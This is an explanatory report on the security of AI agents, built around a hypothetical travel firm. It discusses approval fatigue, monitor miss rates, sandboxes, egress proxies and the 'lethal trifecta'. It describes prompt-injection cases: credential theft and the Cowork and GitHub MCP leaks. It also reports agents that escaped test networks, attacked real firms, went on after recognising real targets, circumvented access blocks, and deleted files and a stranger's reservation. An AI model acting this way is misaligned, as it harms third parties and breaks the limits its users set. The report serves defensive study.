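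Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the Codex team, confirmed "a handful of reports" and explained the usual cause in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces. A setting called HOME tells programs where the user's home folder is. The model tried to point it to a temporary folder, made a mistake, and deleted the real home folder. This mostly happened when Codex ran in full-access mode without a sandbox or OpenAI's automatic review of risky actions.

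By this account, most of the deletions happened with no boundary switched on. Shumer acknowledged that he was using full-access mode. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access* reports that OpenAI thinks the deletions shouldn't happen even in that mode.

OpenAI also had some warning, because its *GPT-5.6 system card*, a safety report, found that GPT-5.6 went beyond what users intended more often than GPT-5.5 did, though the rates remained low. A low rate still produces accidents when enough people use a product, and any of them could lose their whole home folder.

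OpenAI promised new instructions for the model, more steering towards safer modes and extra safeguards in the software around it. In August, Renascence's *OpenAI fixes Codex bug that deleted user files without consent*, which relies on The Decoder's reporting, said that Codex now checked the target of a deletion before carrying it out, and that OpenAI had closed a route by which users could enter full-access mode by accident. The deletion check addresses this mistake but not commands that damage files in other ways, so it can't replace a sandbox.

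### Approval by a person

Claude Code at first followed the advice of 2023 and asked the user before doing anything except reading. Within weeks Anthropic saw approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention to each request as they see more of them. In May 2026 it reported that users approved about 93 per cent of requests, and in August it reported 97 per cent.

Most commands are harmless, and a careful reviewer would approve them too, so these figures don't prove that people approved commands without looking. The comparison with plans is stronger evidence. According to Anthropic, users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude presents for a whole piece of work.

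Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on coding tasks in a test environment. Once in each session, the researchers replaced the text of an approval request with a clearly dangerous command, which did nothing if approved. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session but fell to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automatic checker blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent. The testers caught only six that the checker missed, so adding a human reviewer would have raised the total to 943.

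The testers had little to lose, so people may take more care with their own files. Anthropic also published the result to explain why it was making the checker the default. Even so, real users would have to do several times better than the testers for approval to be a dependable barrier. Anthropic also reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with the permission checks switched off.

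Asking for approval less often should help. Jarmak suggests requesting it for a meaningful decision, such as one deployment plan for one service, rather than for every small operation within it. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) describes a gate that sorts actions by how much damage they could do and whether anyone could undo it. Software first blocks actions that are never acceptable, then allows those with little risk, and sends only the rest to a person. This is close to what OpenAI's researchers proposed in 2023, but adds that harmless requests must be removed for the serious ones to get any attention.

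A sandbox can remove many permission requests, because an action that can't reach anything important doesn't need approval. When Anthropic added one to Claude Code, requests fell by 84 per cent.

Approval must also come before the action to protect the user. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, people reported three flaws in Claude Code that allowed actions before approval. The simplest, according to Anthropic, could affect a programmer who downloaded a stranger's project to review it. The project could contain a settings file with a command for Claude Code to run automatically. Claude Code read that file while starting up, before it asked whether the user trusted the folder, so the command ran on the programmer's computer before the programmer had agreed to anything.

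Anthropic fixed all three by making Claude Code wait for the user's answer before it reads or runs a project's settings. The flaw also shows why categories 3 and 4 are not fully separate. If a program will later run what a settings file contains, anyone who can write to that file can run a command. A firm that gives an agent write access should keep such files out of the agent's folder or make them read-only.

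### Checking by a second model

Anthropic's alternative to constant user approval is auto mode, in which a second model checks actions before they run. Reading files and editing inside the project skip this check. A fast first stage allows or blocks every other action, leaning towards blocking. If it blocks an action, a slower second stage reasons about the action and may allow it.

The checker receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations so that the agent can't persuade the checker to approve an action. It also withholds the files and web pages the agent has read, which partly addresses the 2023 worry that one instruction hidden in a web page could hijack both models. Without those files and pages, the checker sometimes can't tell where the agent got a name or number.

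In Anthropic's tests, the checker missed about 17 per cent of overeager actions and blocked 0.4 per cent of harmless ones. The fast stage alone missed only 6.6 per cent of overeager actions, but it blocked 8.5 per cent of harmless ones, which would have interrupted people constantly. Anthropic accepted more misses to reduce interruptions. In most of the misses it examined, the checker had detected the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed change hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history.

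The 83 per cent figure comes from only 52 real actions, of which the checker missed about nine, so the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 per cent. The miss rate also depends heavily on the task. BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a test that used deliberately varied and often vague requests, such as cleaning up branches or restarting a service. In that test, 81 per cent of the risky actions went through. Some never reached the checker, because edits inside a project skip it, but it missed 70 per cent of the risky actions it did examine. Another Claude model did most of the risk labelling, with some human verification, so these figures are uncertain too.

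Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3 per cent of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Together with the experiment, though, the comparison is decent evidence that the checker is better than a tired person. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

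At Anthropic's rate, the checker misses 17 out of every 100 overeager actions, so if the travel firm's coding agent attempts one a week, about nine a year will run. The damage they can do depends on where the agent is running. The worst of them would waste an afternoon in a temporary copy of the project, but could delete the home folder in a programmer's own account.

### Three ways to isolate an agent

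Anthropic uses a different kind of isolation for each of its three main products. In claude.ai, the chat service, Claude runs code in a temporary container, an enclosed space on Anthropic's servers that lasts for one session. Claude Code uses a sandbox on the user's machine, in which the operating system restricts certain programs. Cowork runs code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system and files.

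| | Temporary container | Sandbox on the user's machine | Virtual machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it protects | The user's whole computer, since no code runs there | Files outside the project, from changes; the network is off by default | Everything on the computer outside the shared folder |
| What an error can still damage | The session's temporary files | The project folder | The shared folder |
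| What it costs | A short start-up, no lasting workspace and no access to the user's own files | Little delay, but the user must understand commands to judge exceptions | Starting a whole second system |
| What security staff can see | Nothing on the firm's own computers | Probably most activity, as the programs run on the ordinary system | One closed process, with event logs available afterwards |

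The container has the smallest blast radius, and it discards any planted files when the session ends. But a programmer who wants an agent to work on a large project for a week needs the files to persist, and uploading them for each session is tedious.

The sandbox fits that work better, though it has two weaknesses. In Anthropic's version, the agent can still read files outside the project, including any saved password that the user's account can open. A process outside the sandbox can also let a particular command run without restrictions, and a persuasive injected instruction or a user who clicks "approve" out of habit may cause it to do so. The sandbox therefore still relies on a person who understands commands, which is reasonable to expect of most programmers but not of most office workers.

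Anthropic chose a virtual machine for Cowork for this reason. The user's passwords stay outside it, in the computer's own protected store. In the first version, the agent itself also ran inside the virtual machine, and nothing outside could grant exceptions. This made Cowork unusable whenever the virtual machine failed to start. Anthropic then moved the agent's main loop outside, so that the agent could still talk to the user and help fix the fault, but the code that the agent runs stayed inside. The company says this made little difference to security, because the virtual machine still restricts which files and connections that code can use.

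The virtual machine also limits what the firm's security staff can see. Many companies install software that monitors each computer for suspicious programs, but it can't inspect Cowork's virtual machine. Administrators can collect event logs later, but Anthropic concedes that this isn't live monitoring. A firm that has to monitor all its computers continuously may prefer weaker isolation that lets its software inspect the agent's activity, or may require logs before it allows the product.

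OpenAI's researchers doubted in 2023 that sandboxes would contain very capable agents. The evidence so far is mixed. Anthropic says the widely used components of its isolation have held up, and that the failures came in parts it built itself. But Claude models have also escaped a sandbox to finish a task. Well-tested isolation is still the best protection available against a bad command, and it makes greater autonomy reasonable. Huang and Zhou observe that the sandbox in Codex CLI allows it to offer a mode where the agent works without asking for permission.

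One of the travel firm's programmers has 12,000 files on a laptop, 800 of them in the project the agent is working on, and a saved key that opens the firm's online file storage. Without isolation, one bad command can delete all 12,000 files and another can use the key. In a sandbox like Claude Code's, the agent can change only the 800 project files, but it can still read the other files and the key. In a virtual machine that shares only the project folder, it can reach only those 800 files.

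The firm's nightly backup covers its servers, so the 12,000 files can be recovered only if the programmer also keeps copies there. Restoring the key from a backup would not undo a leak, so the firm has to cancel it, issue a new one and find out what anyone did with the old one in the meantime. If the laptop was offline throughout, nobody else used the key, but if the agent had a network connection, the key may already be on someone else's computer.

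## From late 2024: agents that can send data over the internet

In October 2024 Anthropic released a trial version of computer use, a feature that let its Claude models operate a computer through the screen. Software sent the model a screenshot, the model replied with a place to click or text to type, and the software carried out the action and took another screenshot. OpenAI's Operator, released in January 2025, did the same in a web browser on OpenAI's servers. A user could ask for a hotel room in Lisbon, and the agent would search, compare prices and fill in the booking form. Similar products followed in 2025, while coding agents used the network to download packages and look up information.

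The assistants of 2023 could fetch web pages, but mostly to read them. A networked agent (category 5) can also submit forms, upload files and run programs that open their own connections.

### What an outbound connection adds

An agent with an outbound connection can send out anything it can read. Suppose an injected instruction reaches the travel firm's assistant while it is working for a clerk who can open 2,000 customer records. At half a kilobyte each, the records fit in a one-megabyte file, which takes about a second to send. An alert that goes off at 20 records should stop the agent automatically, because the agent may have sent the data before a person reads the alert.

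The programmer's agent can leak something much smaller, the saved key to the firm's online file storage. Anyone who receives this line of text can use it from their own computer, so disconnecting the agent doesn't end the incident. The firm can cancel a leaked key but can't change a customer's date of birth, and restoring a backup doesn't undo either leak.

An agent that can fetch pages but not submit forms can still send data out, because the address of a page can contain data, as the image address did in EchoLeak.

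An outbound connection also lets an agent reach other people's computers. Up to category 4, a runaway agent at the travel firm mostly harms the firm and its customers. A networked agent can break into the website of a stranger who never agreed to that risk and has no say in how the firm contains its agents. Several incidents in 2026 were of this kind.

### Egress control, step by step

Egress control is a limit, enforced outside the agent, on where it can send data. It usually has three parts:

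1. **Deny by default.** The sandbox or virtual machine starts with no route to the internet, so any program the agent runs fails to connect, whatever address it tries.
2. **Approve destinations.** An administrator lists the few addresses that the agent's task requires.
3. **Check each request.** The only open route leads to a proxy, a program outside the agent that receives every request. It compares the destination with the list, then forwards or refuses the request and keeps a record.

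Suppose the travel firm approves only one site, a package registry that distributes software. The coding agent can download a package because the registry is on the proxy's list. A hidden instruction in the package's documentation then makes the agent try to send the saved key to an unfamiliar address. That address isn't on the list, so the proxy blocks the request and the key stays on the laptop. The proxy can do this without detecting that the request is malicious, and its record of the refusal may be the first sign of an attack.

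A list of forbidden addresses would be much weaker, because an attacker can set up a new address in minutes. The proxy must also run where the agent can't reconfigure it, and every other route to the internet must be closed. Even the lookup that turns a site's name into a numeric address can carry a little data, so the firm must also control where the agent sends those lookups.

This arrangement suits a coding agent better than a browsing agent. A research assistant that compares hotels can't work from a list of ten addresses. The firm could give it the open web but keep customer records and keys out of its environment, and have a separate agent without web access handle the records. If someone tricks the research assistant, it can leak little more than hotel prices, though it can still do damage on other people's sites.

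### A harmful prompt from a trusted user

In February 2026 Anthropic ran an internal exercise in which a researcher tricked an employee into starting Claude Code with a harmful prompt. The prompt came in an email that looked like a colleague's request for help, and it read like routine instructions. One of the setup steps was to read a file of saved cloud credentials and send the contents to an outside address. Anthropic tried the prompt 25 times, and Claude sent the credentials out 24 times.

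The 25 runs repeated one prompt, so the 96 per cent measures how reliably that prompt worked, not how many employees would fall for such an email. Still, it is far above the success rate for single attempts on Anthropic's benchmark. Anthropic says the model's defences depend on what the user intends. Here the user had supplied the instruction, so a classifier had nothing unusual to detect. Anthropic adds that a human contractor would have followed the same script.

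Asking for approval would probably not have helped much, because the attacker had already fooled the person who would give it. Anthropic concludes that only limits on the environment work here: a file boundary that keeps the credentials out of reach, and egress control that blocks the transfer whatever the reason for it. Claude Code's sandbox provides only egress control by default.

When staff shared the prompt on Slack to discuss it, someone pointed out that some of Anthropic's internal agents read Slack and might come across it. The team added a distinctive string of characters to the thread so they would notice if an agent read the prompt.

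### When data leaves through an approved address

Egress control can fail even when the proxy works as designed. Someone outside Anthropic reported such a flaw in Claude Cowork. Cowork's list of approved destinations included Anthropic's API address, because the product can't run without it. But that address also accepts file uploads to any customer's account.

In the reported attack, a malicious file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's own Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions and used the key to upload other files from the folder to that account. The proxy let the files through because the destination was on its list of allowed destinations. The attacker got the files even though the proxy and the virtual machine both worked correctly.

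Anthropic's fix checks whose account a request uses as well as where it is going. A new proxy intercepts traffic to Anthropic's services and passes only requests that carry that Cowork session's token, so it rejects requests that use an attacker's key. It also blocks request options that could make Anthropic's server fetch data from elsewhere. The proxy runs inside the virtual machine because Anthropic's servers can't distinguish a Cowork request from any other customer's. Code that took complete control of the virtual machine might therefore be able to switch the check off.

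Anthropic had thought of its list of approved addresses as a filter on destinations. It now suggests treating each entry as a grant of capabilities, because approving an address approves every function available there. For example, programmers approve a package registry so that their agents can download software, but the registry also accepts uploads from anyone with an account.

A simple proxy can't distinguish downloads from uploads, because most web traffic is encrypted and the proxy can read only which site a request is going to. To allow downloads and refuse uploads, it has to decrypt the traffic. That takes more work, and passwords and customer data then pass through the proxy in readable form.

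### Connections that nobody knew were open

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs for similar cases and reported its findings in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

All three incidents happened during tests with Irregular, a company that builds and helps run such evaluations. The models had to break into a fictional network and retrieve hidden information. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open. The models found real systems and attacked them as part of the exercise, mostly using basic methods such as guessing weak passwords.

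- In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web address matched the fictional company's name. It took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data, which Anthropic considers the most serious damage.
- In one run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on the public registry for Python software. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from it to get further into that company's systems.
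- In another run, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

The models responded differently to signs that the targets were real. In all four of its runs, Opus 4.7 eventually recognised in its written reasoning that the company was real, but it continued the attack. Mythos 5 noted that publishing the package would be wrong on the real internet, then concluded from weak evidence, including the year 2026 on the systems' clocks, that it was in a simulation. The research model, the newest of the three, stopped once it concluded that its target was real, but it had already broken in. Anthropic sees this as a possible sign of improvement but warns that three incidents are not a controlled comparison.

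Anthropic stopped its cybersecurity tests on 23 July, the day the review began, and contacted the three organisations on 27 July. It had reached two of them by the time it published its account, and neither had noticed the intrusion. The earliest incident dated from April, so Anthropic itself had missed at least one for about three months.

OpenAI reports a similar case at Irregular. A misconfiguration let an OpenAI model reach a real website, where it appears to have exploited a basic weakness and then used credentials it found. Irregular had found no effect beyond that site's data, though its audit was still under way. It paused the tests, added safeguards and told OpenAI about related incidents involving other AI developers in the same test environment. One contractor's network settings can therefore affect agents from several developers.

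Anthropic thinks that checking every route to the internet beforehand and watching the logs during the tests could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely. It also thinks a prompt that stated which systems were in bounds would probably have helped. Checking the routes is more dependable than relying on the prompt, because Anthropic's prompt contained a false statement about the network. Trying to open an outside web page from the test machine could have exposed the error.

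### Connections left open on purpose

The *Incident Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge by seven models in July 2026. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the classifiers that developers use to block misuse, to measure the most that the models could do.

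In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but it acknowledges that several cases came close and that preventing harm depended on people being alert.

Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs went out of bounds, compared with one of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35 and none of the other models' 44. But the runs weren't independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions on a public site, and later agents found and used them. Most of the actions belonged to a single line of activity.

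None of the agents tried to break out of AISI's virtual machines or attack its other systems. The virtual machines protected AISI, but they did not protect anyone outside AISI because the network was open. The activity began on 25 July, and AISI noticed it on 28 July, when its general security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert.

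AISI already used detailed network controls in all its other tests and is now adding them to these, along with monitoring that can block an action as it happens. Its staff will also have to justify internet access each time.

An OpenAI agent that broke into an Australian government website in June 2026 also had internet access by design, because its task was to research medical spending on the web. The site publishes statistics about Medicare, the country's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents tabled in parliament. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from another agency, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then got into the Medicare portal and retrieved both public and non-public data. It was an internal agent without the usual safeguards on OpenAI's public models, and TechRadar's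 *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* describes the work as an internal capability evaluation.

OpenAI told the Australian authorities that the agent had read parts of the portal's program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. The company found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records or credentials, or deleted anything. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. He also described the agent's interactions with three other government sites, including the institute's, as entirely normal. Later documents describe the failed attempt to get non-public data, which is hard to reconcile with his account.

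OpenAI had recorded the breach internally by 12 August, during a review of billions of runs. It notified the government on 10 September, 84 days after the breach, by emailing an inbox for security tips from the public. Staff didn't process the email for almost 36 hours. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, criticised OpenAI for the delay. According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), he also wanted the investigation to explain why the government's own systems hadn't detected the breach.

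The minister responsible for the old portal asked for its data to be moved to a better-protected site. In November Albanese said that Australia would require AI companies to report such incidents and would set up a regulator. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that the government plans to introduce the legislation in 2027.

### What the tests can show about ordinary use

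In the Anthropic and AISI cases, the testers had removed safeguards that ordinary customers get and told the agents to break into something. So the results can't show how often an office assistant would attack a stranger's website.

The two sets of rates also differ widely. Anthropic found six runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500, while AISI found ten in 122, or about one in 12. Much of this gap probably comes from what each counted. Anthropic's total includes every run in which Claude could have obtained internet access. AISI's covers a single hard challenge with the internet switched on, and in some runs a faulty prompt made the challenge seem impossible to solve within the rules.

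The incidents show that current agents can get into poorly protected real systems and may try to when a task seems to require it. Anthropic says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what its agents did. This is plausible, but it is Anthropic's own judgement. Anthropic has been discussing an independent review with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and AISI intends to have one too.

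The Medicare case is closer to ordinary use. OpenAI's agent lacked the usual safeguards there too, but its task was to look up health spending, which any customer might ask for. When the portal blocked its access to some information, the agent found a way around the block. The overeager coding agent behaved similarly when it failed to log in to a service and went looking for other access tokens. The Medicare case shows that an agent can break into a system without anyone asking it to, though a single case can't show how common this is.

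The lack of similar reports from ordinary firms isn't very reassuring. Anthropic and OpenAI found most of these incidents by searching huge numbers of recorded runs, and the Australian government and the two organisations that Anthropic reached had noticed nothing. A travel firm that keeps no record of its agents' outgoing requests would be even less likely to notice such an incident.

### Writing the travel firm's list

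The firm's coding agent needs to reach a package registry, the firm's code-hosting site, and its online file storage. Before approving each address, someone should ask what data a stranger with an account there could receive from the agent.

- **Package registry:** The agent only needs downloads. The firm can keep a download-only copy of the packages on its own server and approve that address instead.
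- **Code-hosting site:** Anyone can open a public project there. The agent's login should be able to write only to the firm's own projects, and the proxy should refuse requests that use any other login.
- **File storage:** The provider may serve thousands of other customers at the same address, and an attacker could be one of them. The proxy should pass only requests that use the firm's account.

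The agent should not be able to reach the programmer's saved key. Cowork gives its virtual machine a limited token for each session, which can stop working without affecting the user's own login. If the firm did the same, a leaked token would expose only what that session could reach, and the firm could cancel it as soon as someone noticed the leak.

The 2,000 customer records have no such substitute, because the clerk's assistant needs the real ones to answer refund questions. But it doesn't need the open web. If its model runs on another company's servers, that company's address may be the only one on its list of allowed addresses. Cowork's files leaked through this kind of address, so the proxy should check that every request to that address uses the firm's own account.

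## From 2025: agents connected to outside services and accounts

In November 2024 Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for linking agents to other software. Until then, a developer who wanted an agent to read a calendar usually had to write code for that particular agent and calendar. With MCP, a developer writes a small program for the calendar, called an MCP server, and any agent that follows the standard can use it. Each server offers one or more tools, such as "find an appointment" or "move an appointment".

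The MCP standard spread quickly in 2025, and OpenAI and Google adopted it too. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) gives the example of an unofficial MCP server for Google Calendar that appeared online in December 2024. Anthropic added a calendar connector to its own chat product in April 2025, and OpenAI did the same in August.

A networked agent can open a hotel's website as any visitor can. A tool-connected agent (category 6) also has a login. At the travel firm, it can open a clerk's mailbox and take any action there that the clerk has allowed.

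### What the published tools do

Stein, who works at AISI and the University of Oxford, collected 177,436 tools from 19,388 public MCP servers, covering November 2024 to February 2026. A language model sorted the tools by what they do, and human checkers agreed with it 81 per cent of the time. About 51 per cent of the tools read data, 13 per cent analyse it, and 36 per cent act, for example by editing a file or sending an email.

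Over the 16 months, action tools rose from 27 to 65 per cent of downloads. Most of this growth came from general-purpose tools, such as those that control a whole browser or computer.

Stein had download figures for only 3,854 of the servers. These figures count installations, not uses, and leave out the ready-made connectors that people switch on inside a chatbot. Software work accounts for about 90 per cent of the downloads, so the figures mostly reflect programmers trying things out and are little help in estimating how many office workers let an agent send their mail.

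### From consent to tool call

Suppose a clerk at the travel firm connects an assistant to a mailbox that an outside provider runs.

1. **An administrator enables the connector.** In Claude Cowork this makes it available to staff but doesn't yet open anyone's account, as Clinton (2026), in *Zero risk isn't the job*, explains. Clinton is Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer.
2. **The clerk consents.** The clerk logs in on the mail provider's own page, which lists the permissions that the assistant's software wants. The password goes only to the provider.
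3. **The provider issues a delegated token.** This is a string of characters that lets the software do the listed things in the clerk's account.
4. **The model requests a tool.** It produces text that names a tool, such as "search mail", and gives the search terms. The connector attaches the token and sends the request to the provider.
5. **The provider returns the result.** It checks the token, runs the search with the clerk's rights and sends back the messages, which the software adds to the model's input.

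An agent can use an account without the access token entering the model's context. In Cowork's remote sessions, a proxy outside the sandbox adds the token to each request, so an injected instruction can't make the agent reveal it. But the agent can still misuse the account through its tools.

The provider treats the agent's request as the clerk's because the token identifies the clerk. The provider's records may show only the clerk's name. Clinton contrasts this with a service account, which does one job and has no person attached, and with an employee who sits at the keyboard and answers for what happens. An agent that uses someone's identity in systems the person isn't watching falls between these two and is the hardest case to investigate.

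The firm should keep its own record of every tool call so that, if a message disappears from the mailbox, it can check whether the clerk or the agent deleted it. Cowork can send administrators the tool's name, the inputs, the user's identity and whether the call succeeded.

### How an approved connection causes harm

A token often permits more than the task requires. A clerk who wants the assistant to find one hotel confirmation may have to let it read the whole mailbox, because the provider offers no narrower permission.

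Even a narrow permission can cover actions nobody intended. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) describes a hypothetical agent that processes invoices, notices that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse, and tries to renew it so that its work can continue. The supplier and the amount may be within its payment limits, but no one asked it to commit the company to a new contract. An employee would probably have asked first, and conventional software would have stopped because renewal wasn't in its rules.

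Tools can also change after someone has approved them. A firm can inspect a program on its own computer and keep using the same version, but a remote tool runs on someone else's server, and Anthropic warns that its behaviour can change at any time. A connector that can only read data today may be able to write it after an update. OpenAI advises firms to block any new action until the person responsible for the connector has reviewed it. For remote tools outside its own reviewed directory, Anthropic suggests testing with fake data first.

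The third risk remains even if the tool never changes. A mail connector can work perfectly and still return a message that a criminal wrote. Checking the connector's code doesn't help, because the hostile text is in the data it returns.

### The GitHub case

In May 2025, researchers at Invariant Labs, which sells security tools for agents, showed how this could happen with GitHub's official MCP server. GitHub stores programmers' projects in public and private repositories. Anyone can report a problem in a public repository by opening an "issue", a short post.

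Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes a demonstration with a public repository for a simple game and several private repositories. The researchers posted an issue containing hidden instructions in the public repository. Acting as the owner, they then asked Claude Desktop, running Claude 4 Opus, to look at the game's open issues. The agent read the issue, opened the private repositories and put information from them into a proposed change to the public repository, where anybody could read it. The leak included the names of private projects, the owner's salary and the owner's plan to move to South America.

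Heise's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* explains that the agent could open the private repositories because the server used the user's account. The user had asked about one public project, but the login also covered the private ones. Claude Desktop asks users to approve each tool call by default, which might have stopped the leak, but Invariant Labs says many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching.

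Egress control wouldn't have stopped the attack either. The agent used only GitHub to read the hostile post, fetch the private data and publish it, and any programmer's list of approved addresses would include GitHub.

This was a demonstration, and Invariant Labs reports no real victims. It also found no bug in the server's code, so GitHub couldn't fix the problem alone. Invariant Labs recommends giving the agent access only to the repositories it needs, and allowing it only one repository per session. The second rule would have stopped an agent that had started on the public game from opening a private repository. It would also prevent legitimate tasks that need two repositories at once.

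### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Each of the GitHub server's abilities was reasonable on its own, since programmers want an agent that reads bug reports, looks at private code and proposes changes. The leak was possible only because the agent could do all three, so a review that approved each tool separately would have missed it.

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) argues that an agent is open to data theft if it has access to private data, reads content that an attacker could have written, and can communicate with the outside. Companies that found this weakness in a single product have usually fixed it by blocking the route by which data left. But when a user combines tools from different makers, no single company can do this, and Willison criticises MCP for encouraging such combinations.

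Four months later, Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turned the idea into a design rule. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- A: it processes untrustworthy input.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it changes something or communicates externally.

If a task needs all three properties, a person must approve the agent's actions or another reliable check must validate them. Meta's third property is broader than Willison's because it covers making changes as well as sending data out. For example, an agent that reads strangers' emails and can delete customer records but can't send data out would pass Willison's test and fail Meta's.

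An assistant that reads mail, opens web pages and sends messages shows how tools combine:

| Tools | Private data | Text from outsiders | A way to send data out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read mail | Yes | Yes | No |
| Open web pages | No | Yes | Yes |
| Send messages | No | No | Yes |
| Read mail and open web pages | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Read mail and send messages | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Open web pages and send messages | No | Yes | Yes |

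No single tool has all three properties, but two of the three pairs of tools do. Taking away the ability to send messages isn't enough, because data can still leave in a web address, as in EchoLeak.

The Rule of Two leads to the same conclusion and suggests possible changes. The assistant could read only mail from trusted senders and stop using the open web. The travel firm can't do this, because its refund requests come from strangers, and even a trusted sender may forward a stranger's text. The assistant could instead work without private data, but then it couldn't use a real mailbox.

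The remaining option is to control what the assistant sends out. It can draft messages for a clerk to send, which Clinton also recommends as the default for an agent that handles email and web searches. Its browsing needs a limit too. In Meta's example of a travel assistant, the agent can open only addresses from trusted sources, not ones it has composed itself. The travel firm could use the pages on its own list of hotels. Having clerks send the messages works only if they read the drafts, and Meta acknowledges that people may confirm a warning blindly.

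Both tests flag a large share of useful agents. In *Inside the lethal trifecta*, an article for the security company Sophos, McKerchar argues that people want agents to read their data, understand outside information and act on it, which is the dangerous combination. He says the best-known attacks are still mostly research demonstrations, but cites a Google study of public web pages that found a 32 per cent rise in malicious injection attempts between November 2025 and February 2026. A firm that fails the test can therefore keep the agent, but needs a barrier outside the model.

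### Harm with no attacker

An agent can pass either test and still be unsafe. Both tests deal with attackers who plant text, and Meta says its rule doesn't cover an agent's own mistakes or excessive permissions. One of its examples is an internal coding agent that can change live systems but reads only text from trusted authors. This agent satisfies the rule but could damage those systems by misunderstanding a request.

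Clinton goes further than Meta, arguing that the risk specific to agents is "near zero" if an agent takes in no untrusted content. The coding agents that deleted their users' home folders are evidence against this, since no attacker was involved. Clinton's own article also describes an agent at Anthropic that read only internal material. After it was upgraded to a newer model, with the same tools and instructions, it asked another agent to write a fix that nobody had requested. A person reviewed the fix before it went live.

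A case from Australia shows how such a mistake can harm a stranger. In August 2026 the Australian Broadcasting Corporation (ABC) reported on a man called Andrew, who works for a company that sells AI products. He was trying out OpenClaw, an open-source agent program, with a model that Willison (2026) identifies as Claude Opus 4.6. According to NDTV's *AI Assistant Hacks Gym Booking System*, he asked the agent to book one of his gym's popular morning classes. The agent found a flaw in the booking software and reserved classes months further ahead than the gym allowed.

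Andrew was also fourth on the waiting list for a class later that week, and he asked whether the agent could move him to the top. The agent removed the person in first place. Engadget's *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system* quotes the agent's message that it had "tested this" and that Andrew had moved from fourth to third. When he asked it to undo the change, it replied, "I can't add them back."

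Accounts differ on what Andrew asked and what the agent did. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) reports that he asked the agent to move him up, while NDTV reports that he asked only whether it was possible. If NDTV is right, the agent treated a question as permission to act. IBTimes UK's *AI Assistant Hacked Gym Booking System, Deleted Stranger's Reservation* says the agent took the first place for him, which doesn't match the agent's own message.

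According to IBTimes UK, the gym's website showed members certain limits, but the underlying system didn't enforce them or check whether a cancellation came from the member who had made the booking. Andrew had the agent report the flaw to the software's supplier. IBTimes UK implies that the flaw has since been fixed, but the supplier told the ABC that it doesn't discuss specific security matters.

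The damage was one lost place in a queue. According to the agent, the other member would have to rejoin at the back. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that anyone told the member what had happened. They had not chosen to use an agent and had no way to stop this one.

The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) responded the day after the ABC's report. ASD (2026) pointed out that the user hadn't explicitly approved the removal and that the agent couldn't reverse it. According to GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026), ASD advises individuals to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and recommends human review, especially where an agent's actions may affect other users.

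The second recommendation is more useful than the first. The danger came from what the booking system let the agent do to other people. The task itself, booking a gym class, seems about as low-risk as a task can be, and Engadget notes that companies routinely advertise agents with this kind of errand. But the agent could remove someone from the list and couldn't put them back. Before a firm lets an agent take an action, it should check whether the same login can undo it.

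### Why a list of permitted tools works better

A firm that wanted to list forbidden combinations of tools would have to examine every pair and group of three, and repeat part of the work whenever a remote tool changed. Ten tools make 45 pairs and 120 groups of three. An eleventh adds 10 pairs and 45 groups of three.

Listing what each job needs and refusing everything else is easier than listing every forbidden use. The travel firm's refund assistant needs to read a request, find a booking and issue a refund. These three tools make only three pairs and one group of three, which a person can check in an afternoon. If the firm leaves out something the job needs, a clerk will soon complain, but it may not notice a gap in a list of forbidden uses until the agent or an attacker finds it.

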